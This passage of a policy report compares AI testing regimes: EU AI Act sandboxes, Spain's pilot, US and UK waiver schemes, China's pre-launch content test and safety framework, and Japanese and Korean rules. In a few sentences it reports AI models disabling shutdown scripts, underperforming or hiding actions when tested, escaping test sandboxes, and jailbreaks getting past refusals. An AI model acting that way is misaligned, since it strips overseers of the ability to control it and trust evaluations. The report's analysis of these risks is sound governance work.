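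At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, what happened and what both sides learned. The firm can use the report as evidence that the program complies. Other authorities must take it "positively into account", but it doesn't certify compliance, and they can still find that the program breaks the law.

The exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A job applicant may therefore never learn what testing found about the program that rejected her. Authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports or summaries of those reports, but neither has to cover any one product in detail.

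### Fines, damages and personal data

A firm in a sandbox can't be fined for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protects firms less than it might seem, because most of the duties on high-risk systems apply only once a system is on the market or in service, which happens after the sandbox.

Protection from fines under other laws could matter more. If the data protection authority helped supervise the test and advised the firm on compliance, it cannot fine the firm under data protection law either. It's unclear how reliable this protection would be, because the Act also says it does not affect the powers of data protection regulators.

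Even in the sandbox, the start-up remains liable for damage to third parties, so an applicant who suffers discrimination during the test can still sue. I expect insurers to care more about this liability than about the fines.

Sandboxes relax ordinary rules most clearly for personal data. Under the European Commission's *Article 59*, a firm in a sandbox may reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a hospital's old scans could help to train a program that detects tumours. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of a few listed areas, such as health, energy or transport safety, and anonymous or synthetic data must be inadequate for the job.

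The firm has to keep the data in an isolated environment, delete it afterwards and make no decisions about the patients based on the test. The Lisbon start-up probably couldn't use this rule, since commercial hiring is not on the list.

### Testing on real people

The Act has a separate procedure for firms that want to test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces the text of the procedure. The firm sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

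The test may last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In the hiring example, a recruiter would have to be able to put a wrongly rejected candidate back on the shortlist.

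As an exception, the police can run tests without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test has no negative effect on the people concerned and their data is deleted afterwards. People who don't know about a test can't complain about it, so enforcement depends heavily on the authority's inspectors, who may arrive unannounced.

The real-world testing procedure originally covered only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to AI in some regulated products, such as toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in other products, such as cars and aircraft, under national frameworks that they must first notify to the Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates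 the new provisions to August 2, 2026.

### A later deadline and one finished sandbox

Member states had until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. A country can also meet the requirement by joining an existing sandbox, if that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

Member states needed the extra year. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The count covers 26 of the 27 member states. No newer count seems to be available, although the Act requires the AI Office to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes. Spain's pilot has since closed, so no sandbox from that count is known to be operating, at least until Spain opens its next round.

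The common rules were late too. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), was still commenting on it in March. Until the rules apply, each country has to design its own procedure.

Ahern (2025), who studied the early preparations, warns that differing national approaches could undermine a uniform reading of the Act. Firms might also choose the most lenient sandbox. Article 58 makes this worry more serious because it calls for participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effect across the EU. If one country issues favourable exit reports too easily, authorities in the other 26 have to give them weight. Without that recognition, though, a small firm might have to go through a sandbox in every country where it wants to sell, and few would do so.

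### Spain's pilot

Spain adopted the legal basis for its pilot sandbox in November 2023, well before the AI Act was final, and opened applications in December 2024. The digital ministry received 44, according to its announcement *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), though the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, counts 41. The ministry chose 12 systems, aiming for variety.

| Area | Systems selected |
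|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of emergency calls in Galicia |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines; facial recognition in crowds |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; matching of freelancers to projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents in transport networks; cybersecurity for remote control of electricity distribution |
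| Machinery | Airbus assistant that answers questions about operating instructions |
| Medical products | Sleep treatment at home; automated phone calls to monitor patients |
| Laboratory diagnosis | Risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes |

The participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. Forty independent experts advised them. The authorities that might later have to police such products also took part, including the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the air safety agency, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025).

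The testing consisted of simulated conformity assessments, which are rehearsals of the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), they covered governance and paperwork, such as human oversight and whether the firm could trace its data, as well as technical matters, including error rates, robustness and demographic bias. For the age checks at vending machines, a bias test might compare how often the system mistakes adults for minors in different ethnic groups.

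The main product of Spain's sandbox was a set of 16 guides, published in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, 13 explain technical requirements such as risk management and cybersecurity, and the last is a set of checklists. The guides aren't binding, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, planned to revise them once the Digital Omnibus became law. They are still useful to small firms because the harmonised standards that should have explained the same duties don't exist yet.

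It's harder to say how much the pilot contributed to the guides. AESIA explains that earlier versions existed before the project started and that participants helped to test and improve them. This is a sensible way to write guidance, because firms that try to follow an instruction will quickly discover if it doesn't make sense.

The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports that 11 of the 12 systems had completed the programme when it closed on June 12, 2026, but doesn't explain what happened to the twelfth. The ministry's announcements contain no error rates or bias figures, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the facial recognition system improved. AESIA plans new calls for applications under an AI bill that the Spanish government approved in May.

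The Omnibus has postponed until December 2027 most of the high-risk rules that firms prepared for in the sandboxes. Firms that have already finished therefore have time to fix the problems they found, though some will have changed their products so much by then that they will need to repeat the exercise.

### Schemes that suspend the rules

The European sandboxes mainly help firms comply with the law, while American schemes and one proposed in Britain temporarily exempt firms from some legal requirements.

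| Scheme | What it can relax | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines, and some limits on reusing personal data | As agreed in the plan | Due in every member state by August 2, 2027 |
| Utah's AI learning laboratory | State rules and penalties, by individual agreement | 12 months, with one extension, as first enacted | Created in 2024 |
| Texas sandbox | State licences and other state rules | Up to 36 months | In force since January 1, 2026 |
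| US SANDBOX Act | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Introduced in September 2025; does not appear to have passed |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Selected regulations | Not settled in the proposal | Proposed in October 2025 |

Utah is the best example of what a waiver can do. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The test needed a waiver because the ordinary rules require a licensed person to make the decision, and guidance alone cannot override them.

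Texas can't waive the main prohibitions in its AI statute for firms in its regulatory sandbox. Participants must submit quarterly reports on their systems' performance and user feedback.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would do the same with federal regulations. A company would ask the White House science office for a waiver, and if the agency responsible for the rule missed the deadline to object, the bill would treat it as having no objection. Silence has much milder consequences under the EU's 30-day rule, because the test goes ahead under the ordinary safeguards, while under Cruz's bill silence could remove the safeguard itself. The bill will lapse in January with the others pending in Congress.

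The British government's AI Growth Lab was still a proposal when its call for evidence closed in January 2026. Ministers suggested letting firms test products under temporarily modified rules in areas such as healthcare and transport, while keeping some protections, including workers' rights, unchanged. They had not decided whether one central body or the existing regulators should run it.

The case for waivers is strongest when a rule forbids a product altogether, as with the prescription renewals, because nobody can find out whether the rule is still needed unless someone is allowed to operate without it. The objection is that users carry the risk. A patient may take the wrong pills before a doctor cancels the renewal.

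Utah's review of the first 250 renewals is a reasonable answer to that, provided the state publishes the doctors' findings and is willing to stop the test. A waiver is much harder to defend if the firm's only objection to the rule is the expense, because the test will only confirm that the product is cheaper without the rule.

### Do sandboxes work?

Most of the evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016, so researchers have had time to see what happened to participating firms. Studies summarized by Marcelin suggest that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. The World Bank also found benefits but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

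The best-known study is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They think investors learned more about the firms and worried less about regulation.

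These results are encouraging, but the FCA did not pick firms at random. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in its first two rounds, and 41 of those firms reached testing. It wanted firms that had a real innovation and were ready to test it, qualities that investors also look for.

Comparing admitted firms with rejected ones can make a sandbox look effective when it isn't. Suppose 100 firms apply and the regulator admits the 25 most promising. Of these, 15 (60%) go on to raise money, compared with 15 (20%) of the 75 it rejects. If the same 15 admitted firms would have found investors anyway, the sandbox had no effect on fundraising, even though admitted firms were three times as likely to raise money.

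Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that the regulator has accepted but not yet admitted, since both groups passed the same selection. Admitting qualified applicants by lottery would be better, but regulators dislike lotteries because they want to spend their time on the most useful cases.

Even a well-designed study of funding would not show whether sandboxes make products safer, because investors may favor a product simply because a regulator has looked at it. To show an effect on safety, a study would have to count errors or complaints and compare them with those of similar products that never went through a sandbox.

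Spain's pilot can't settle this because it had 12 participants chosen for variety, no published measurements and no comparison group. The ministry could still ask the firms it turned down how well they are handling the same duties. If those firms, using only the free guides, have managed as well as the participants, Spain should probably spend its money on better guides.

The benefit to regulators is easier to believe, though nobody seems to have measured it well. The Bank of Spain, for example, will have to judge credit-scoring systems under the AI Act, and its staff have now watched a firm try to comply.

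### Why they reveal little about frontier models

A sandbox tests a product in its intended use. The Airbus assistant in Spain's pilot runs on Gemini, Google's frontier model. A test can show whether the assistant gives a mechanic the right step from the instructions, and whether the mechanic notices when it doesn't. Nobody in that test has a reason to ask it how to grow a pathogen, and a refusal would show only that the safeguards worked for that one question.

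Airbus also can't give a tester of dangerous capabilities the version of Gemini they would want, one without safeguards, because Airbus is Google's customer and only Google can supply that version.

The conditions for real-world testing support the same conclusion. The firm must get consent from the people involved and be able to reverse the system's decisions. Those are good rules for hiring software, but a test of whether an agent will attack strangers' computers could never meet them, as AISI's July incident showed. Such a test belongs in a contained environment.

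FARI, a Brussels research institute, argues that sandboxes should focus on systems subject to obligations under the Act, mainly high-risk ones. Small firms that apply get free entry and other help, but a frontier developer has lawyers to interpret the law and little reason to volunteer for extra supervision.

The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for certain systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A frontier developer could in principle test its chatbot there. But the AI Office doesn't have to create the sandbox, small and medium-sized firms have priority, and the developer would still be testing a finished product rather than the underlying model. The Commission already has stronger powers over the model itself under Article 92.

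## China's test before public launch

China requires companies to test generative AI services before offering them to the public and, unlike the EU, sets pass marks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 kinds of harmful content. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The test supports a filing with the internet regulator, which 1,245 services had completed by October 31, 2026.

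The test examines what a chatbot tells its users. It covers problems such as separatism, sex discrimination and leaked trade secrets, but reveals little about whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. China has addressed that kind of danger since 2024, so far mostly through voluntary guidance.

### From a 2023 rule to a national standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, already had a filing system when chatbots arrived. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Providers had to file any algorithm with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" and carry out a safety assessment. The phrase roughly means that the algorithm could shape what many people think or move them to act.

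In July 2023, seven Chinese ministries and agencies applied the same idea to chatbots and image generators in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Digital Policy Alert). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence the public in this way. The requirement doesn't depend on training compute, so a small model with a popular app needs a filing, while a huge model that a company uses only internally does not.

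The Measures are binding, but they don't explain what the assessment should contain. That task went to TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the current version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, on April 25 of that year, and it took effect on November 1.

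The State Administration for Market Regulation classes GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. But the company must still file, and the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, according to its introduction. A company that ignored the standard would have to convince the regulator with other evidence of safety, as companies that refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice must.

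Companies including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably kept the pass marks achievable for the firms that have to meet them.

### What the test contains

The company first builds three banks of questions, then draws random samples from them. Appendix B of the standard gives the minimum numbers.

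| Part of the test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 answers marked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

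The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial ones.

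The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. It must update its question banks at least once a month, which partly addresses the problem NIST faces with fixed lists of attacks.

The third bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive. Its subjects include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. For example, a model should refuse to write a leaflet urging violence against an ethnic minority, but it should explain which ethnic groups live in Yunnan.

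The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any other processing, so a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user shouldn't improve the score. The 90% pass mark allows 100 harmful answers in 1,000, but the public may see fewer than the test finds. CAISI and AISI test without the outer safeguards for a similar reason.

The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software separately checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

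### An invented chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot called Lantern. It tests one version, retrains the model and tests it again.

| Check | Pass mark | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark 1,000 answers | At least 900 clean | 934 | 921 |
| Software marks 1,000 answers | At least 900 clean | 951 | 938 |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 refusals | 291 | 283 |
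| 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 refusals | 24 | 9 |
| Overall | All four | Fail | Fail |

The first version of the model refuses too many ordinary questions, at 8%. The engineers adjust it to refuse less often, but it then answers 17 questions it should have refused, two more than the limit. Good scores elsewhere don't compensate, because the model must meet every requirement to comply with the standard.

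The second failure could be bad luck. With 300 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a model that refuses 95% of such questions in the long run would fail this check more than 40% of the time. The standard does not seem to limit how often a company can draw a new sample, so Lantern might pass the next day without any changes.

The averages can also hide a serious weakness. If the refusal bank has 500 questions and 20 of them concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of the 20. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would still refuse 96% of the sample. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but would need larger samples, because 12 questions are too few to measure a rate of 95%.

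### Who runs the test and who checks it

The provider normally tests its own service. It writes the questions, draws the samples and marks the answers, and has to repeat the assessment after important updates. Regulators and third-party assessors can also use the standard's sampling methods as a reference. They can, for example, check whether at least 10% of the company's data-source records are in order, interview the staff who monitor the service, and put questions to the model themselves.

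CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, as saying that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-check some of them and carry out spot checks. Under Article 19 of the Measures, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms on request. The standard doesn't specify how much of a company's test regulators should repeat, so outsiders can't tell how often regulators catch companies that score themselves too leniently.

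Providers file through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office publishes the totals. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports a total of 1,245 by October 31, 2026, including 133 from the previous two months. The notice doesn't give the number of services that failed or withdrew, which would be a much better measure of how strict the test is.

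An app that only calls a filed model needs a lighter registration with the local office, and 955 apps had registered this way by the same date. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Users can therefore check whether a chatbot is on the register, a check that most countries don't offer.

The rules also apply to models that run on a phone or laptop. The standard requires on-device services to screen their output with tools such as keyword lists, and to keep safety logs. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI service had completed filing for tablets and laptops.

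### Why a pass says little about dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of human control. A question about making a nerve agent could fit under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the test would record only whether the answer was acceptable, not how much information about nerve agents the model contains or what a skilled person could get out of it in two days.

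A model can also refuse a plain question but answer it when it's disguised, as DeepSeek's most secure model usually did when CAISI tried a common jailbreak. A model with that weakness could still pass the Chinese test, because Appendix B contains no instruction to try jailbreaks on each question. The standard does require companies to monitor for injection attacks once the service is running, and to regularly inspect the model for backdoors.

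The filing system also doesn't cover the period before a public launch. A model can escape from a test environment, as happened to American companies in the summer of 2026, before any member of the public has used it. The problem is no longer limited to American companies. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed an AISI sandbox in August.

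### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's main document on these dangers is a voluntary framework that TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has updated every September since 2024. The first edition said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third on September 14, 2026.

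TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disable shutdown scripts, and models that deliberately perform worse or hide their actions when they recognise a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their test scores. TC260 accepts that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. AISI has had the same difficulty with recent American models.

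The framework is also fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It says that outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, while anyone can remove an open model's, and the developer can't fix every copy. The acknowledgment of open models' risks is notable because most leading Chinese models are open.

On catastrophic risks, the framework calls for research into criteria that countries could agree on, which suggests TC260 doesn't consider the existing ones settled. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the framework is not mandatory but regulators can use it as a yardstick. GB/T 45654 also began as a TC260 document and is still only recommended, so the framework might gain force in the same way. For now, no filing procedure appears to require a test of dangerous capabilities.

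Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, told CNR that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. The national standard had covered some of these areas for almost a year by then, which suggests that companies have made more progress on paperwork than on testing.

### Institutes and company promises

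China has no single public tester like CAISI or AISI. Its closest counterpart in international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 whose members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it does not appear to have the power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

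Some of the members do test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for a range of Chinese and foreign models, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are well over a year old. A developer whose model crossed a red line would not have broken any Chinese rule.

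In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the country's AI Industry Alliance, which include a promise to red-team their models. This goes further than the filing test in one respect, because red-teaming involves looking for unexpected failures, but the public can't check whether a signatory has done it.

### The rules of 2026

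China's new rules in 2026 mostly address particular products. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to the user. The guidelines address the kind of behaviour seen in the summer's incidents much more directly than the filing test does, but a duty to improve is harder to enforce than a pass mark.

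Separate measures on services that imitate human companions took effect in July, and one such service completed filing in September or October. The government has also started building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the concerns the benchmark addresses, so the benchmark may turn out to be another test of ordinary reliability.

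China may extend its rules to models that nobody has yet offered to the public. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes planned standards that would cover AI systems from development onwards, but gives no timetable. Officials also say they are speeding up work on a general AI law.

### Is the test a tool of censorship?

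Critics argue that China's test exists mainly to control speech, and much of the standard supports that view. Its list of risks begins with inciting subversion and includes "harming the national image", a category an independent tester would be unlikely to choose. The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values but a minimum of only 100 for each form of discrimination. A user who keeps entering forbidden content can lose access to the service.

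The rule against excessive refusals requires a chatbot to answer most of the sampled questions about China's political system, but the content test can mark a critical answer as harmful. The rule therefore doesn't protect dissent, and companies are safest building models that answer political questions in the approved way. The test may be one reason DeepSeek's models repeated more Communist Party narratives than American models did in CAISI's evaluation, although the training data could also explain it.

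But the criticism applies to only part of the test. Most of the risks, including racial and sex discrimination, defamation, and leaks of personal information, would fit easily into a European or American evaluation. A government could delete the political categories and keep the sampling rules, the pass marks and the check on excessive refusals. The result would be a test of ordinary chatbot safety with clearer numerical targets than anything NIST has published for developers to meet.

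### Can a test before launch work at this scale?

The Chinese system is the best evidence that a government can require tests before launch without stopping launches. The CAC's offices handled 133 filings in two months. By May 2026, CAISI had reported fewer than a third as many evaluations in almost two years. CAISI and AISI estimate that Chinese developers have remained only months behind the American frontier.

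The comparison makes China look better than it should, because its test takes far less work. People have to mark about 1,600 answers for each service, counting the two refusal checks. At three minutes each, that takes 80 hours, or two weeks for one person. An uplift study in biology needs dozens of volunteers as well as expert markers. We therefore can't infer much from a thousand content tests about whether China, or anyone else, could run a thousand tests for biological weapons.

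The filing system also doesn't catch everything. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, over ten times the number of filed services. Some of these may have broken other rules, such as those on content, so the figure doesn't measure how many had skipped the filing. CSET, which translated the national standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts because of "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Companies that release a new version every few weeks have an incentive to reuse the last version's test results.

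A government testing for dangerous capabilities would have far fewer models to examine, because China probably has only a handful of developers near the frontier. The CAC already has the local offices, the register and a procedure that companies must complete before launch. It would also need testers who understand weapons and hacking, and questions that the companies had not written.

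## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other states without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have to deal with foreign companies' models. Japan publishes guides to testing under a law without penalties. South Korea has placed legal duties on developers of very large models since January 2026, but has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Singapore offers free testing tools for voluntary use.

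A study of twenty jurisdictions, published in August 2026, found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law.

### Japan's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps. It covers systems that include a large language model. Its main intended readers are the companies that develop or supply these systems, including both the executives who approve red teaming and the managers who run it.

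Suppose an insurer in Osaka has a chatbot that answers customers by searching the company's documents. In steps 1 to 5, the insurer decides to form a red team, sets a budget, hires outside testers if it needs them, and plans the work. It also prepares a test environment and agrees on whom the testers should alert if they find something serious.

In step 6, the team works out what could go wrong with this system. If the document store includes other customers' claims, a leak of their medical details is an obvious risk. In step 7, the team chooses where to attack, for example through the chat window, and plans how. In step 8, the testers try single prompts to see which ones the chatbot mishandles, then use the results to attack the whole system.

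The team keeps records and wraps up the attacks in steps 9 and 10. The last five steps cover the analysis, a draft report for colleagues to review, the final report, a plan for improvements and a later check on them.

The guide tells companies to fix even flaws that harm nobody directly. If the chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, for example, no customer suffers, but an attacker can use them to design a better attack. This is good advice because companies often rank flaws by immediate damage and put off fixing the small ones.

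In March 2025, the institute revised the guide after red-teaming a system that, much like the insurer's, retrieves documents before answering. It published the paperwork from that exercise as an example. A small company would probably find this more useful than another list of principles, and NIST's draft on misuse has nothing as practical for a firm that only wants to test a chatbot. But the Japanese guide covers attacks on working systems, so it would help less in testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

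A companion guide lists ten perspectives to check, according to Japan AI Safety Institute slides. They include toxic output, misinformation, privacy, robustness and high-risk or unintended use. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guide sets no pass marks for them.

Japan is also trying to keep its test questions from becoming outdated. On October 14, 2026, the state research institute NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced that they would put an "active evaluation platform" into practical use. The platform will keep checking generative AI with borderline questions instead of relying on a fixed set, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The partners hope to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027.

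### Why Japanese companies might follow voluntary advice

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not penalise private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. On paper, a Japanese company can ignore the 15 steps without penalty, just as an American company can ignore NIST's guidance.

Japanese government guidance may be more binding in practice than it is formally. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues, who studied twenty jurisdictions, that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was telecommunications, where the government issued guidance on screening suppliers for national security. The guidance didn't name a supplier, but everyone understood which one the government meant.

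This is one person's account, and it probably applies best to companies that deal with a ministry every month. An American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to worry about displeasing an official.

Japan has more control over suppliers when the government is the buyer. A guideline revised in June 2026 requires companies selling generative AI to the government to complete check sheets on testing. It also requires the system to be verified before release and again after a major update to the underlying model. If the Osaka insurer's supplier also sold its chatbot to a ministry, it couldn't switch to a newer model without repeating the verification. The insurer would benefit only if it received the same version.

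Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that a draft revision of Japan's national AI plan, released in June 2026, calls for more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. Officials had in mind the cyberattacks that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might make easier. They had finished the previous plan only about six months earlier.

### South Korea's duties on very large models

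South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) goes further, with Article 32 requiring companies to identify, assess and mitigate a covered system's risks throughout its life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents and, according to Chambers, submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties apply only to systems that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

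| | EU AI Act | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Effect of crossing the threshold | Law presumes systemic risk, but the developer can contest it | Duties apply only if the other two conditions are also met | Some duties apply, with more for companies earning over $500 million |
| What the developer must do about risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Identify, assess and mitigate risks | Follow its own published framework |

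A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's testing duty but be exempt from Korea's Article 32, even if it were unusually good at hacking. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would meet Korea's compute condition, but its developer could still dispute whether it meets the other two conditions.

The duties in Article 32 may not apply to any Korean company yet. Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, on published estimates, no company based there had trained a model above 10^26 operations by July 30, 2026. They include South Korea in this group, so on those estimates Article 32 could only have bound foreign developers. The Act covers foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets (Cooley, 2026). Some foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, which gives the ministry a contact in Korea.

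DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says that the minister can carry out fact-finding investigations. Fines come only after an investigation and an order to correct the problem, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small sum for a frontier developer. The Ministry of Science and ICT has promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. Korean campaigners criticised the delay, and Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network complained that the Act prohibits no uses of AI.

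The Act also gives Korea's AI safety institute a basis in statute, as the US International Trade Administration notes. The British institute has no such basis, and neither institute has enforcement powers. The Korean institute's legal basis therefore mainly protects it from closure by a minister.

### The argument over the Korean reporting rules

The Act leaves the details of Article 32 to a binding notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then have seven days to report its first response and 15 days to report the outcome, including the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat.

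The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait. The alliance belongs to an official study group that has been reviewing the Act since March 2026, and it argued that companies might otherwise build procedures for rules that soon change.

Its best objection concerns companies that modify somebody else's model. The draft counts fine-tuning towards the compute threshold, and a company whose substantial changes bring a model under Article 32 takes on all the duties. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. A company in Seoul then adds 6 × 10^24 operations of further training, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

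If the model meets the other two conditions, the Seoul company has to assess risks from the original training, which it never saw. The American developer did about 94% of the training but has no duties under Article 32. Few companies fine-tune on this scale, but the result is so odd that the ministry should fix it. The alliance proposes limiting the modifier's duties to risks that its own changes create. This would be fair to the Seoul company but would leave nobody responsible for the risks from the original training.

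The alliance is also right that the definition of an incident is vague. It covers any case where a risk to basic rights becomes real, and the Korean constitution's basic rights include equality, privacy and property, so a chatbot that wrongly accuses someone of fraud might qualify. The alliance warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks, because a risk they never identified is harder to report.

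Its complaint about the 24-hour deadline is weaker. The Korean rule would be stricter than California's usual 15 days, but companies would at first have to report only that an incident had happened. Postponing the whole notice would also prolong the period in which companies have a duty to assess risk but little binding detail on how to do it.

### What Singapore's tools ask a tester to do

Singapore has put most of its effort into free tools. They differ mainly in what they test.

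| Tool | Subject of the test | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
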